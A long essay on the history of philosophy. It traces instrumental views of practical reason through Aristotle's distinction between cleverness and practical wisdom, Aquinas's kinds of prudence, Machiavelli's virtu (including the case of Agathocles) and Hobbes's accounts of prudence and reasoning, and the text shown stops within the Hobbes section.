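# Instrumental conceptions of practical reason from Machiavelli and Hobbes to Kant, and the orthogonality thesis

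## Practical wisdom and cleverness in Aristotle and Aquinas

Practical reason is the capacity people use when they think about what to do. On an instrumental conception, it is skill in finding the means to whatever ends a person already has. It does not cover where those ends came from or whether they are good. Historians of philosophy usually look for the origins of this idea in early modern Europe, above all in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, with Niccolò Machiavelli as a political forerunner. Immanuel Kant included it in a larger theory on which reason also requires some actions unconditionally, and twentieth-century decision theorists formalized it mathematically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, the rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends has been widely regarded in the modern era as the only unproblematic requirement of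 practical reason.

Instrumental reason is reasoning about which means will achieve a given end, without assessing the end. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Someone might catch a bus to get to work, work to earn money, and earn money to feed her children, which is probably her final end. She uses instrumental reason to choose the steps toward that end, which she takes as given.

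People who say that reason is "only instrumental" can mean several different things, and these meanings have often been confused. Suppose a woman runs a fake investment fund. She picks savers who dislike asking questions, pays the early ones out of later deposits so that word spreads, and keeps a second set of accounts for the auditor. She wants to be rich and doesn't much care who loses money.

The possibility claim is that a person can be very skilled at choosing means and still have bad ends. Hardly anybody denies this, and financial news includes examples of such people.

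The scope claim, that reason can assess means but not final ends, is much stronger. A friend could reason with the fraudster about whether the auditor will notice, or whether money will bring her the respect she hopes for, because both questions are about cause and effect. But if she wants wealth for its own sake and does not care about the savers, the scope claim implies that no argument could show that she has made a mistake. The possibility claim does not imply this, because she might be superb at planning and still be irrational about which ends are worth pursuing, much as a fine chess player can reason badly about money.

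Now suppose that an argument does convince her that the fund is wrong. According to the motivation claim, belief or reasoning cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so she will carry on until her new belief connects with something she wants, such as a clear conscience or a night's sleep.

This claim is easily mistaken for the scope claim, and philosophers still dispute how far the two are independent. Paul Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* discusses Christine Korsgaard's distinction between doubting that reason can settle our ends and doubting that reason can move us. Korsgaard held that the second doubt depends on the first. If reason could establish which ends are right, it would move people so far as they were rational, just as a sound argument convinces them so far as they are rational, and anyone left unmoved would be less than fully rational. Russell replies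 that accepting a conclusion does not by itself make someone act, and that saying rational people respond to reasons does not explain how reasons produce action. His objection seems fair as far as it goes, and it is enough to justify treating the claims separately here, since one can think the fraudster's ends contrary to reason and still doubt that reason alone could make her give them up.

The last claim, the naming claim, is that the word for practical intelligence should not imply approval of the ends it serves. English speakers readily call the fraudster clever, hesitate to call her prudent and refuse to call her wise. Someone who accepts the naming claim wants a word that applies equally to her and to an honest fund manager of the same ability. This is partly a proposal about vocabulary, so evidence cannot settle it, though there can be better or worse reasons for it.

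### Aristotle on cleverness and the need for virtue

The early moderns inherited a view of practical reason from Aristotle, who wrote in the fourth century BC. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his treatise on how to live well, he uses different words for the ability that the fraudster has and the virtue that she lacks. He reaches this distinction by asking what practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of deliberating well about how to live, is for. Knowing which things are healthy does not make anyone healthier, so why should knowing which things are good make anyone act better? People who are already good do not seem to need practical wisdom, and people who are not good could take instructions from somebody wise, as patients obey doctors without studying medicine.

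He answers in chapter 12 of *The Intellectual Virtues*, the sixth book of the treatise (1144a23–b1, by page, column and line of the standard Greek edition). He first says that virtue of character, meaning settled traits such as courage, generosity and justice, makes us aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. He then points out that people can do just things without being just, for example by obeying the law grudgingly or doing the right thing by accident. To be good, they have to choose the action for its own sake.

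Virtue makes the choice right, but carrying it out takes a further capacity, which Aristotle calls cleverness (*deinotes*). This is the ability to do whatever leads to a goal one has set, and to achieve it. The definition allows any goal. If the goal is noble, the cleverness deserves praise, and if it is bad, the cleverness is *panourgia*, roughly "knavery". Practical wisdom differs from cleverness but requires it, so a kind person who bungles every attempt to help is not practically wise.

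Aristotle argues that a clever person with a bad end cannot be practically wise, because practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best. Its starting-point has the form "since the end, what is best, is of such and such a nature", and every later step depends on what the reasoner takes that end to be. A fraudster who takes it to be wealth may reason faultlessly from there that her scheme will bring wealth and that she should carry it out. But Aristotle says that what is really best is evident only to a good person, because wickedness distorts us and deceives us about the starting-points of action. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

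Translators disagree about the wording, which matters for the naming claim. When the target is bad, W. D. Ross's version has "mere smartness", while an older rendering of *The Intellectual Virtues* has the power of the villain. In the next sentence of the older rendering, people apply the word "clever" to the prudent and to villains alike; in Ross's, they call even the practically wise "clever or smart". *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, an article in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, prefers "cunning" for *deinotes*, on the ground that Greeks of the time commonly used the word for people who got their way by deceit. Aristotle uses it without that overtone. So he saw the need for a term that carries no approval and supplied one, but he would not use the term for practical wisdom in that way.

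The article also argues that cleverness, for Aristotle, is the ability to carry out a decision successfully, which is separate from working out what to decide. For example, a woman who has decided to offer money to her proud, unemployed brother still has to judge whether to raise the matter at his house or over lunch, which words to avoid, and what to do when he first refuses. On this interpretation, practical wisdom guides these choices too, which is why borrowed advice can't replace it. A person who merely follows a wise friend's instructions is like someone in a bar who copies the sounds of Spanish from the next table, perhaps perfectly, without speaking the language.

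The argument rests on the claim that vice hides the right end from view, but a fraudster must know a great deal about honesty, since she makes her living by imitating it. Aristotle himself allows that weak-willed people, who act against their own decisions, keep the right starting-point although they lack practical wisdom. So people who are not good can still have the right end in some form.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* suggests a way around this, using Sarah Broadie's distinction between a guiding end, which is specific enough to act on ("help my brother"), and a defining end, which is the general concern behind it. Someone who offers his brother money to avoid gossip has the right guiding end but the wrong defining end, and will presumably help only as much as he must to avoid the gossip. On this reading, only the good person grasps the feature that makes helping worth doing for its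 own sake.

That makes Aristotle's conclusion more believable, but also closer to being true by definition. If practical wisdom includes seeing the point of generosity as generous people see it, then only generous people can have it. His remark about vice is still a substantive claim, because it implies that the fraudster has got something wrong. A defender of the scope claim will answer that she has made no mistake, since she understands honesty perfectly well and doesn't care for it. In chapter 12, Aristotle asserts that wickedness deceives but gives no argument against this description of her.

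In chapter 13, Aristotle adds that full virtue needs practical wisdom, just as practical wisdom needs virtue. Some people are naturally inclined to kindness or bravery from childhood, but this inclination is like bodily strength without sight, and will not reliably produce good action until understanding directs it. Such natural virtue stands to full virtue roughly as cleverness stands to practical wisdom. Natural virtue and cleverness can occur separately, as in a well-meaning blunderer or a competent crook, but full virtue and practical wisdom occur only together.

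### Whether Aristotle was a forerunner of Hume

In one place Aristotle can sound like an instrumentalist. In *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, the third book of the treatise, he writes that "we deliberate not about ends but about how to achieve ends." A doctor takes for granted the end of healing, an orator that of persuading, and a statesman that of producing good government, and each deliberates about how to reach it. If there are several ways, the deliberator looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring it about, and keeps working backwards until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle compares this to the analysis of a figure in geometry, where the last thing found is the first thing to construct. If a step turns out to be impossible, for example because it requires money that nobody can raise, the deliberator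 gives up.

Aristotle also says in Book VI that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom deals with what leads to it. Together, these claims make him resemble Hume, who in the eighteenth century made reason the servant of the passions. Character supplies the goals, and reason is used to find the means. Jessica Moss's *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) is the most developed modern defence of taking such sentences at face value. On her interpretation, the content of our goals comes from character, the trained condition of the non-rational part of the soul. People learn to find certain things pleasant and so to see them as good, and practical wisdom then works out how best to achieve them.

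The reasons for resisting the full Humean picture vary in strength. One concerns Aristotle's examples. A doctor does not, as a doctor, deliberate about whether to heal, but the same person might well deliberate about whether to remain a doctor. The passage shows that every piece of deliberation takes some end as fixed, but not that there is an end which no deliberation could ever examine. This is right, but it doesn't settle the question, since a Humean will say that the series of fixed ends must stop at a final end.

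Another reason is that the Greek phrase English versions translate as "means" is literally "the things towards" the end, which is broader and can include working out what an end amounts to. A man who has resolved to be generous to his brother can't act on so general a goal until he decides what generosity would be in this case. Deciding that is very different from choosing the quickest way to achieve a goal that is already specific.

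*Reason in Action in Aristotle* also points out that when Aristotle's sentence about the target assigns one role to virtue and another to practical wisdom, this does not imply that neither contributes to what the other does. A few lines later, Aristotle similarly says that virtue makes the *choice* right, and nobody takes him to mean virtue alone, because he goes on to say that there is no right choice without practical wisdom. If full virtue already involves reason, as chapter 13 says, then reason also helps set the target. This seems to be the best of the textual arguments. The article ends with a more radical proposal, that both sides of the dispute ask how reason can affect action from the outside, through beliefs and desires, whereas for Aristotle skilled or generous action is itself an exercise of reason.

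Contemplation is also a hard case for Moss's reading, as she acknowledges. In Book X Aristotle argues that the happiest life is one of contemplation. Nobody acquires a taste for contemplation by habit, as children do for fair play, so the intellect seems to supply that goal. Moss answers that it does so only by building on what a well-trained character already finds attractive, but her critics think this concedes the main point.

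The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* lists several theses that people have in mind when they call practical rationality purely instrumental. One is that all deliberation is about means, so there is no room for serious evaluative thought about ultimate ends. Aristotle agrees that deliberation is about means, but he considers it only one kind of thinking, and he devotes much of a ten-book treatise to what the ultimate end is. He also holds that some goals are right and that bad people are mistaken about them, whichever part of the soul sets the goal. This is true on Moss's reading too, so Aristotle may be a forerunner of Hume on where goals come from, but not on whether people can be wrong about them.

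### Aquinas's three kinds of prudence

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted Aristotle's account and made it more precise. He calls practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, by the Latin name *prudentia*, so "prudence" here has little to do with caution. In his *Summa Theologiae* he asks whether prudence can be in sinners. There are good reasons to think it can. Christ says in Luke's gospel that the children of this world are more prudent in their generation than the children of light, and plenty of sinners give excellent advice. Against this, Aquinas cites Aristotle's statement that nobody can be prudent without being good. He replies that the word "prudence" covers three things.

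A person who arranges matters well for an evil end has false prudence. Just as we speak of "a good robber", we may call a robber prudent if he devises fitting ways to commit robbery. He has what looks like prudence and uses it to pursue an apparent good.

Imperfect prudence is real prudence that falls short in one of two ways. It may serve only a limited end, like a merchant's prudence in business or a sailor's in handling a ship. Or a person may think well about life as a whole but fail to act. Aquinas divides the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging and commanding, and this person does the first two but never effectively commands himself to act, which is the chief part. A person with perfect prudence does all three well with a view to the good end of a whole human life, and only this is prudence without qualification.

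Aquinas then says who can have each sort of prudence. Only sinners have the robber's sort, and only the wicked have the sort that stops short of action. Sinners cannot have perfect prudence. Both good and wicked people can have the merchant's and the sailor's sort. This shared category improves on Aristotle's chapter, which contrasts only cleverness and complete virtue. Aquinas thus clearly endorses the possibility claim, since on his account a cruel captain who brings the ship home through a storm has exercised real prudence about ships. He adds that sinners can also have Aristotle's cleverness, which he describes as a natural diligence open to good and evil alike.

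Aquinas concedes slightly more than Aristotle does about the word. In Question 55, *Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, he considers the objection that no prudence can be sinful, since no justice or temperance is. He answers that justice and temperance are good by nature, so nobody uses those words in a bad sense. Prudence, however, takes its name from foreseeing, and people can also foresee evil things. Used without qualification, "prudence" is therefore a term of praise, but with something added it can name a fault, as in St Paul's phrase "prudence of the flesh". Aquinas still rejects the naming claim, because the unqualified word implies approval of the end. But he has noticed that the root of the word, foresight, is morally neutral, and a later writer who wanted a neutral sense of "prudence" could simply return to that root.

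Aquinas is clearer than Aristotle about whether practical wisdom concerns only means. In Question 47, *Prudence, considered in itself*, he says that prudence does not appoint the ends of the moral virtues, and he cites Aristotle's sentence about virtue and the target, which Humean readers also rely on. But he holds that these ends must already exist in reason. In theoretical matters, we grasp some principles naturally and derive conclusions from them. In practical matters, the principles are the ends, which are supplied by a part of natural reason he calls *synderesis*, and prudence works out the conclusions, which are the means. A philosopher can therefore hold both that prudence concerns only means and that reason sets the ends, so the first claim does not imply that reason cannot assess ends.

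Aquinas is less clear about how the robber comes to have the wrong end if natural reason supplies the right ends to everybody. He also says that people estimate ends rightly through the moral virtues, which correct their appetites. The likeliest way to reconcile these claims is that everyone has some grasp of the general principles, such as that good is what accords with reason, but disordered desire spoils their judgement about what is good here and now. The robber would then know the general principles but misjudge how they apply to his own case. This is a more plausible picture of a criminal than Aristotle's, on which the right end is not evident to him, though it explains his error less by ignorance and more by desire.

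Question 55 also introduces craftiness, a fault that has no clear place in Aristotle's chapter. Aquinas compares reasoning about action with reasoning about truth, which can go wrong by reaching a false conclusion or by starting from false premises, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Prudence of the flesh corresponds to the false conclusion, since it aims at a merely apparent good. Craftiness corresponds to the false premises, since the crafty person uses counterfeit means, whether the end is good or bad. Guile is carrying out craftiness, mostly in words, and fraud is carrying it out in deeds. The woman with the fake fund would be guilty of all these faults, since she makes riches her last end, lies to the savers, and falsifies the accounts. Aquinas remarks that wrongdoers generally prefer deceit to open violence because deceit is easier.

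Craftiness matters for the instrumental conception because it is a fault in the means, separate from any fault in the end. If reason assesses means only by whether they work, there is nothing wrong with a successful lie told for a good purpose. Aquinas says explicitly that craftiness is a sin even when the end is good, because a good end calls for true means. On that account, a ruler who saves his city by deceiving an ally has failed in prudence, even if the deception succeeds. Machiavelli would later find in rulers of about this kind *virtù*, the ability and energy by which they gain, keep and shape power.

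## Machiavelli on political ability and moral virtue

Machiavelli served the Florentine republic as second chancellor from 1498, travelling on its diplomatic business, until the Medici family retook the city in 1512 and dismissed him. Early the next year, wrongly suspecting him of conspiracy, they imprisoned and tortured him. He then retired to his farm and wrote *The Prince*, a short book of advice for new rulers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, authors in this old genre usually told rulers that the way to a long and peaceful reign was to be personally virtuous and pious. Machiavelli thought instead that a ruler often has to choose between being good and being effective.

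Machiavelli's word for what a ruler needs is *virtù*. In ordinary Italian it suggested moral goodness, much as "virtue" does in English. Harvey Mansfield's translation of *The Prince* (1998) uses "virtue" throughout, which sounds odd but lets readers see where the word recurs. An older English version translates it as "ability", "genius", "talent" and "courage" within two paragraphs, which hides one of the book's main puzzles.

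Machiavelli never defines *virtù*, and some scholars have concluded that he used the word inconsistently. The historian Quentin Skinner (2014) disagrees in *A machiavellista fejedelem erényei*, a lecture published in Hungarian. He counts about sixty uses of the word and argues that they all refer to one cluster of qualities. These qualities let a ruler limit the damage from bad luck and seize the opportunities that good luck offers. They enable him to "maintain his state", which covers both his own position and the institutions he governs, and to do great things that bring him glory. Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, needed a lucky opportunity, but without *virtù* he would have wasted it.

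This account does not mention justice or mercy. It leaves open whether the moral virtues help keep a ruler in power, a question Machiavelli takes up in the middle of the book.

### Learning to be able not to be good

Machiavelli opens chapter 15 of *The Prince* by saying that he will go to the "effectual truth" of the matter rather than what people have imagined about it. Many writers, he says, have described republics and principalities that nobody has ever seen. But people live so differently from how they should live that a ruler who attends only to how they should live will bring about his own ruin. Someone who tries to be good in every respect must fail among so many who are not good. So a prince who wants to keep his position has to learn how to act badly, and should let necessity decide when he does so.

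The conclusion assumes that other people are not all good, and Machiavelli later says that if they were, his advice would be bad. It also assumes that the prince wants to stay in power. A reader of Plato could accept everything Machiavelli says about the world and reply that losing a state is a smaller misfortune than becoming unjust. Machiavelli doesn't answer this objection; he is writing for people who already want to rule.

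Machiavelli keeps the ordinary meanings of good and bad. He lists pairs of qualities for which people praise or blame princes, such as generous and mean, merciful and cruel, faithful and faithless. He says that a prince who had all the good ones would deserve great praise, but that human conditions don't allow this. A prudent prince therefore avoids the vices that would lose him his state, avoids the others if he can, and doesn't worry about a bad name for the vices he needs.

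Chapter 17 gives the harshest example. The Carthaginian general Hannibal led a huge army of many peoples through foreign country, and his men never turned on him or on one another, in good fortune or bad. Machiavelli attributes this to his "inhuman cruelty", which together with his "infinite virtues" made the soldiers revere and fear him. He says Hannibal's other virtues would not have been enough without the cruelty. The word "other" suggests that Machiavelli counted cruelty among the virtues, though this may only be loose phrasing. The Roman general Scipio, by contrast, was so lenient that his armies in Spain rebelled, and he did not punish one of his officers who devastated the Locrians.

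Machiavelli criticizes historians who admire the discipline of Hannibal's army but condemn the cruelty that produced it. Their position seems coherent, however, since people can admire a bridge and condemn the forced labour that built it. But if Machiavelli is right about the causes, the historians can't advise a general to get the discipline without the cruelty.

In chapter 18 Machiavelli discusses promises. He says there are two ways of fighting, by laws, which is proper to human beings, and by force, which is proper to animals. Since the first often fails, a prince must know how to use the second, and should imitate both the fox, which recognises snares, and the lion, which frightens off wolves. Mansfield suggests Cicero's *On Duties* as a possible source. Cicero had compared fraud to the fox and force to the lion to argue that both are unworthy of a human being, so Machiavelli would be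 reversing the point of the comparison. Machiavelli says a "prudent lord" cannot keep his word when doing so would harm him and the reasons for the promise have gone. His model is Pope Alexander VI, who swore the greatest oaths, kept them less than anyone, and always found somebody to deceive.

Machiavelli says a prince should also *seem* merciful, faithful, humane, honest and religious. He may actually have these qualities, provided he can change when he has to. He should not depart from good when he can avoid it, but should know how to "enter into evil" when necessary. Aquinas would have called the fox's deception craftiness, and Kant later attacked the politician who bends morality to his own advantage. Machiavelli calls such conduct prudent, though he still calls the acts themselves evil.

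### Fortune and fixed character

Changing with the times is harder than chapter 18 implies. In chapter 25 Machiavelli estimates that fortune governs about half of what we do and leaves the rest more or less to us. He compares fortune to a river that floods the plain and carries off trees and buildings. Nobody can stop the flood, but people with *virtù* can build embankments in dry weather.

Machiavelli then considers individuals. A cautious man prospers while the times suit caution, but comes to ruin when they change unless he changes too. No man is prudent enough to do this, because he can't go against his natural inclination and can't be persuaded to give up a way of acting that has always worked for him. Kahn (1986), in *Virtù and the Example of Agathocles in Machiavelli's Prince*, observes that human nature itself becomes a torrent here, unable to redirect its course. The ability that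 was supposed to control fortune therefore depends on the luck of having a temperament that suits the times.

Machiavelli nevertheless ends the chapter by recommending boldness over caution, because he thinks fortune favours the young and impetuous. This is hard to reconcile with the argument he has just made, which implies that the bold should also fail when circumstances require patience.

Aristotle held that a settled character makes good choices reliable, but for Machiavelli it also limits the means a person can actually use. A cautious prince might see correctly that he ought to attack at once, and still not do it. This looks a little like the motivation claim, but Machiavelli blames temperament and the habit of success, and doesn't say whether belief alone could move a more flexible man.

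### The case of Agathocles

Agathocles, who ruled Syracuse in Sicily from about 316 BC, is the hardest test of what *virtù* means. He was a potter's son who rose through the army to the high office of praetor. One morning he called together the people and the Senate as if to discuss public business, and at a signal his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens. The Carthaginians then defeated him twice and besieged the city. He left part of his army to defend it, attacked Africa with the rest, and forced the Carthaginians to leave Sicily to him.

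Machiavelli tells this story in chapter 8, on men who gain power through crime. He says that Agathocles combined his crimes with great "virtue of spirit and body". He then says that one cannot call it virtue to kill one's fellow citizens, betray one's friends, and be "without faith, without mercy, without religion", and that such methods can win power but not glory. In the next sentence he speaks of "the virtue of Agathocles" in getting into and out of dangers, which makes Agathocles the equal of any excellent captain. But Machiavelli says that his cruelty and countless crimes keep him from a place among the most excellent men, and concludes that he achieved what he did without either fortune or virtue.

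In the previous chapter, Machiavelli recommends Cesare Borgia, the son of Alexander VI, as a model for new princes. Borgia lured his rivals to Sinigaglia with gifts and reconciliations, and had them killed. He appointed a brutal governor, Remirro de Orco, to pacify the Romagna, and when the people came to hate Remirro, Borgia had him cut in two and left in the public square. If Borgia can be a model of *virtù*, it is harder to see why treachery and murder disqualify Agathocles.

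Some scholars distinguish two kinds of *virtù*. Russell Price argued that Agathocles deserves credit as a soldier, but that the way he seized power permanently stained his reputation as a ruler. Kahn objects that Borgia also secured power by trickery and violence. She also rejects Claude Lefort's suggestion that the difference between the two men lies in Agathocles' low birth and lack of any pretext for ruling. Machiavelli, she points out, elsewhere lets princes shape how they appear.

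Her own explanation stresses the word "called". She argues that no act can be *called* *virtù* once and for all, because *virtù* is the ability to judge what a particular situation requires, which could sometimes be a crime. She thinks Machiavelli's condemnation of Agathocles is a performance. Borgia displayed the body of his minister Remirro so that the people would blame Remirro for the cruelty, and Machiavelli condemns Agathocles to reassure respectable readers. On her reading, anyone satisfied by this has reacted like one of Borgia's subjects and failed a test of *virtù*. The parallel is ingenious, but the theory is difficult to check because any moral judgement in the book could be part of the performance.

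Tavera Villegas (2024) explains in *El Agatocles de Maquiavelo, tres versiones* that John McCormick goes further, arguing that Agathocles is secretly the best model in *The Prince*. In chapter 9, Machiavelli divides every city into the great, who want to oppress, and the people, who want not to be oppressed, and advises princes to rely on the people. The "citizens" whom Agathocles killed were the great. Machiavelli's example there of a ruler with popular support is Nabis of Sparta, whom ancient writers regarded as a tyrant and who also killed or exiled the rich.

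McCormick's reading fits the choice of victims. But Raimondi, in *Agatocle*, notes that Machiavelli could hardly have known the two ancient accounts that present Agathocles as a friend of the people. The Latin translation of Diodorus then available stopped well before the relevant book, and the passage of Polybius was unknown in western Europe until the seventeenth century. If Machiavelli saw Agathocles as a popular reformer, he had to reach that view without these accounts.

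Raimondi takes the denial of glory seriously. He argues that Agathocles had the military part of *virtù* but only some of the political part, because glory requires founding an order that outlives its founder. This would explain why Machiavelli ranks Moses among the most excellent princes, although he says in the *Discourses on Livy* that Moses killed "infinite men" to establish his laws. It also fits Borgia, whom Machiavelli praises but never ranks among them. The weakness of this reading is that in chapter 8 Machiavelli gives Agathocles' cruelty as the reason for excluding him, and doesn't mention a failure to found anything lasting.

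Still, Machiavelli's denial of glory to Agathocles is probably sincere. Raimondi cites another passage, in the *Discourses*, where Machiavelli says that fraud in war is glorious, but that fraud which breaks promises and agreements may win a kingdom but never glory. That passage doesn't discuss Agathocles, so Machiavelli had no obvious need to feign disapproval to reassure a shocked reader.

Machiavelli also withholds the word *virtù* from certain acts and ways of behaving, but applies it to the way Agathocles faced danger, which resolves part of the puzzle. Someone might similarly say there is nothing skilful about robbing an old man and still admire how the burglar crossed the roof. This distinction removes the contradiction between the two neighbouring sentences. It does not explain why Machiavelli then says Agathocles achieved his position without virtue, after saying that virtue carried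 him up through the ranks, or why Hannibal's inhuman cruelty earns him admiration in chapter 17. Machiavelli does not seem to have settled how broadly to apply the word.

The chapter ends with a purely practical distinction between cruelties used well and cruelties used badly. They are "well used", if one may speak well of evil, when a ruler commits them all at once, out of necessity, and then acts for his subjects' benefit. Badly used cruelties start small and multiply. Agathocles used his well, which is why he lived safely for a long time and his citizens never conspired against him.

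### Whether Machiavelli separated ability from goodness

Scholars still disagree about how far Machiavelli meant to separate political ability from moral goodness. Leo Strauss called him a "teacher of evil", while Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought *The Prince* was really meant to teach the people how princes behave.

Skinner holds that Machiavelli treats the moral virtues partly as instruments, which a prince should practise so long as they help him to maintain his state. But he adds in his lecture that the *true* virtues always help, and that princes are ruined by faults that people have misnamed as virtues. Machiavelli's chapter on generosity supports this reading. A prince who wants a reputation for generosity spends lavishly on display, runs short of money, taxes his subjects heavily, and ends up hated. A supposedly mean prince can fight his wars without new taxes, and so is generous to everyone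 from whom he takes nothing. Similarly, Borgia had a reputation for cruelty but brought peace to the Romagna, whereas the Florentines, to avoid that reputation, let the town of Pistoia destroy itself in factional fighting.

The qualification works much less well for promises. Machiavelli says that the prince must sometimes act *against* faith, charity, humanity and religion, not that keeping faith with a treacherous ally is a false kind of faithfulness. The prince would not need to learn how to enter into evil if the true virtues always served the state.

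Erica Benner rejects the usual picture of Machiavelli altogether. Princeton University Press describes the Machiavelli of her *Machiavelli's Ethics* as a philosopher who consistently preferred the rule of law to the rule of men, had a coherent theory of justice, and did not think that the ends justify the means. Nederman (2010) remarks in a review, also titled *Machiavelli's Ethics*, that a casual reader might take the book's title for a joke. In a later book, which Corbett reviews in *Machiavelli's Prince*, Benner calls *The Prince* "a masterwork of ironic writing with a moral purpose" and reads it as showing the disasters that follow when people stop distinguishing just from unjust.

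Some evidence favours Benner's ironic reading, on which Machiavelli means his condemnation of Agathocles and uses the admiration as bait. He spent his career serving a republic, and he says in the *Discourses* that only republics look after the common good. But a preference for republics is compatible with thinking that their founders and generals must sometimes do terrible things, and the remark about Moses also comes from the *Discourses*. Benner's approach also shares a difficulty with Kahn's. Benner can discount the immoral advice as irony, much as Kahn can discount the moral judgements as theatre, so conflicting passages do little to test either reading.

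A third group of scholars asks how new Machiavelli's position was. Mulieri, in *Machiavelli, Aristotle and the Scholastics*, argues that Machiavelli kept part of the Aristotelian tradition on prudence. Machiavelli dropped the practical wisdom that requires good character as a guide for rulers, but made wide use of the political prudence that Aristotle compared to a craftsman's skill. Aristotle had also allowed that under a bad constitution someone could be a good citizen without being a good man. Medieval commentators developed Aristotle's account into a list of separate prudences, for ruling, soldiering and running a household.

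There is little direct evidence that Aristotle influenced Machiavelli. Machiavelli's father borrowed a copy of the *Nicomachean Ethics* when his son was ten, and in 1513 Machiavelli told a friend that he didn't know what Aristotle said about confederate republics. Mulieri's quotations show that, in the *Politics*, Aristotle says rulers must have full practical wisdom but their subjects can manage without it. So Machiavelli did more than select from Aristotle, because he assigned to rulers a skill that Aristotle had thought sufficient only for subjects.

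Machiavelli plainly supports the possibility claim, that skill can serve bad ends. This claim was not new, since Aristotle's concept of cleverness and Aquinas's concept of false prudence already covered people like Agathocles. Machiavelli adds that skill sometimes *requires* bad acts, even from a ruler whose ends are respectable. This addition concerns means more than ends, and it conflicts most directly with Aquinas's rule that a good end calls for true means.

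Machiavelli partly satisfies the naming claim, which requires a word that is neutral about ends. Kahn says that he turns prudence into mere cleverness, and chapter 18 of *The Prince* supports her reading, since the prudent lord there breaks his word. But Machiavelli refuses to call Agathocles' crimes *virtù*, an exception that a fully neutral word would not need.

Machiavelli takes no position on the motivation claim or the scope claim, because he offers no theory of reason. Mansfield comes closest to finding one in his introduction, where he argues that Machiavelli recognises no moral rules except those that human beings make, and points out that Machiavelli never mentions natural justice or natural law. This is partly an argument from silence. Even if it is right, it does not follow that reason cannot assess final ends, since some things could be better to live for than others without there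 being a moral law.

Skinner (2018), in *Machiavelli on Misunderstanding Princely Virtù*, finds a clear order among the goals Machiavelli sets for rulers. Maintaining the state comes first in time, because a prince who loses power can do nothing else, but the highest goal is to do great things that bring honour and glory. In the last chapter of *The Prince*, Machiavelli hopes for a new form of government in Italy that would bring honour to its founder and benefit its people. He takes this ranking for granted, as many of his readers would have done, and never asks what could be said to a prince who fully understood it but preferred to be safe.

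## Hobbes on prudence, reasoning and deliberation

Machiavelli described what able rulers do, but he had no theory of how people think. Thomas Hobbes supplied one in *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of absolute government, written during the English civil wars. He began with the mind because he wanted to derive politics from a few facts about human nature. On his account, thoughts are motions inside the body left over from sensation. Desires are motions too, and practical thinking is thought directed by a desire.

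### Prudence as foresight

The third chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Consequence or Trayne of Imaginations*, deals with how one thought follows another. Thoughts tend to come back in an order in which the senses once received them. Sometimes no purpose directs them. Hobbes recalls a conversation about the civil war in which somebody suddenly asked the value of a Roman penny. He could trace the question from the war to the handing over of the king to his enemies, then to the betrayal of Christ, and then to the thirty pence that Judas received.

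According to Hobbes, when people want something, the desire keeps their thoughts in order. It brings to mind some means that they have seen produce a similar result, then the means to that means, until they reach "some beginning within our own power". For example, a baker who is tired of getting up at two in the morning and wants to sleep until six would have to pay someone else to work nights. To afford that, she would need a second shop, and to get the shop, she would have to sign the lease that is lying on her kitchen table. She can do that now, so her search for means stops there.

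Aristotle's deliberator also works backwards from an end, but to be practically wise he must have the right end. Hobbes's baker only needs to want something and to remember how people have got it. Hobbes thinks animals can search for means in this way too, but he has seen only human beings search in the opposite direction, by imagining that they have a thing and asking what they could do with it.

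The baker uses prudence when she asks what will happen if she signs. According to Hobbes, a person who wants to know how an action will turn out thinks of similar past actions and what followed them. Someone who foresees what will become of a criminal thinks of the crime, the officer, the prison, the judge and the gallows, because he has seen them follow in that order before. Hobbes calls this "foresight", "prudence" or "providence". Aquinas had noted that the word "prudence" comes from foreseeing, but he applied it without qualification only to good people. Hobbes drops that restriction. The baker has watched two cafés open on the same street in spring and close by Christmas, so for Hobbes she is more prudent about the street than a newcomer, whatever her character.

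Prudence in this sense is often good guesswork, but it is still guesswork. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, a shorter treatise dated 1640, Hobbes defines it as "conjecture from experience". He says that if a sign has proved right twenty times for every time it failed, a person may bet on it at twenty to one but may not conclude that it is true. He also thinks experience alone can't teach anyone what is just. Somebody who has heard judges pass the same sentence a thousand times still doesn't know that it is just, because that depends on what people mean by "just". So a person could have a great deal of Hobbesian prudence and no understanding of justice. Hobbes even says that some animals a year old pursue their own good more prudently than a child of ten. That could hardly be true of Aquinas's perfect prudence, which is concerned with the good of a whole human life.

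### Reason as reckoning with words

In the fifth chapter, *Of Reason, and Science*, Hobbes uses the word "reason" for a different ability. Reasoning, for him, is adding and subtracting, and outside arithmetic people add and subtract general names whose meanings they have agreed on. Logicians add two names to make a statement and two statements to make a syllogism. Lawyers add laws to facts to determine whether someone acted rightly.

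The baker reasons in this sense when she reads the lease. The tenant must pay for all repairs, and the lease defines "repairs" to include work on the roof, so the tenant must pay for work on the roof. She needs no experience of leaking roofs to work this out, and no amount of experience would enable a dog to do it.

The two abilities also go wrong in different ways. If the shop prospers after all, her gloomy expectation was an *error*, and Hobbes says that even the most prudent people make errors. A false general conclusion is an *absurdity*, words that could not be true of anything, like "a round quadrangle". Only creatures that speak can produce absurdities, and philosophers do so most of all, because they don't begin by defining their terms. Prudence comes from experience alone, but people have to work for reason by fixing the meanings of words and then proceeding methodically from them.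 Children have no reason until they can talk. Most adults can reason a little, as when they count, but they seldom use reason to run their lives.

Hobbes illustrates the difference between prudence and science with two swordsmen. Both have a natural dexterity with their weapons, but one also knows exactly where he can hit his opponent, or be hit, in every possible posture. Prudence is like the dexterity, and science, which careful reasoning produces, is like the added knowledge. Hobbes calls science infallible, but he warns against mistaking false rules for it. A swordsman who trusts a bad teacher's false rules gets himself killed, and people with only natural prudence are better off than people who have reasoned badly.

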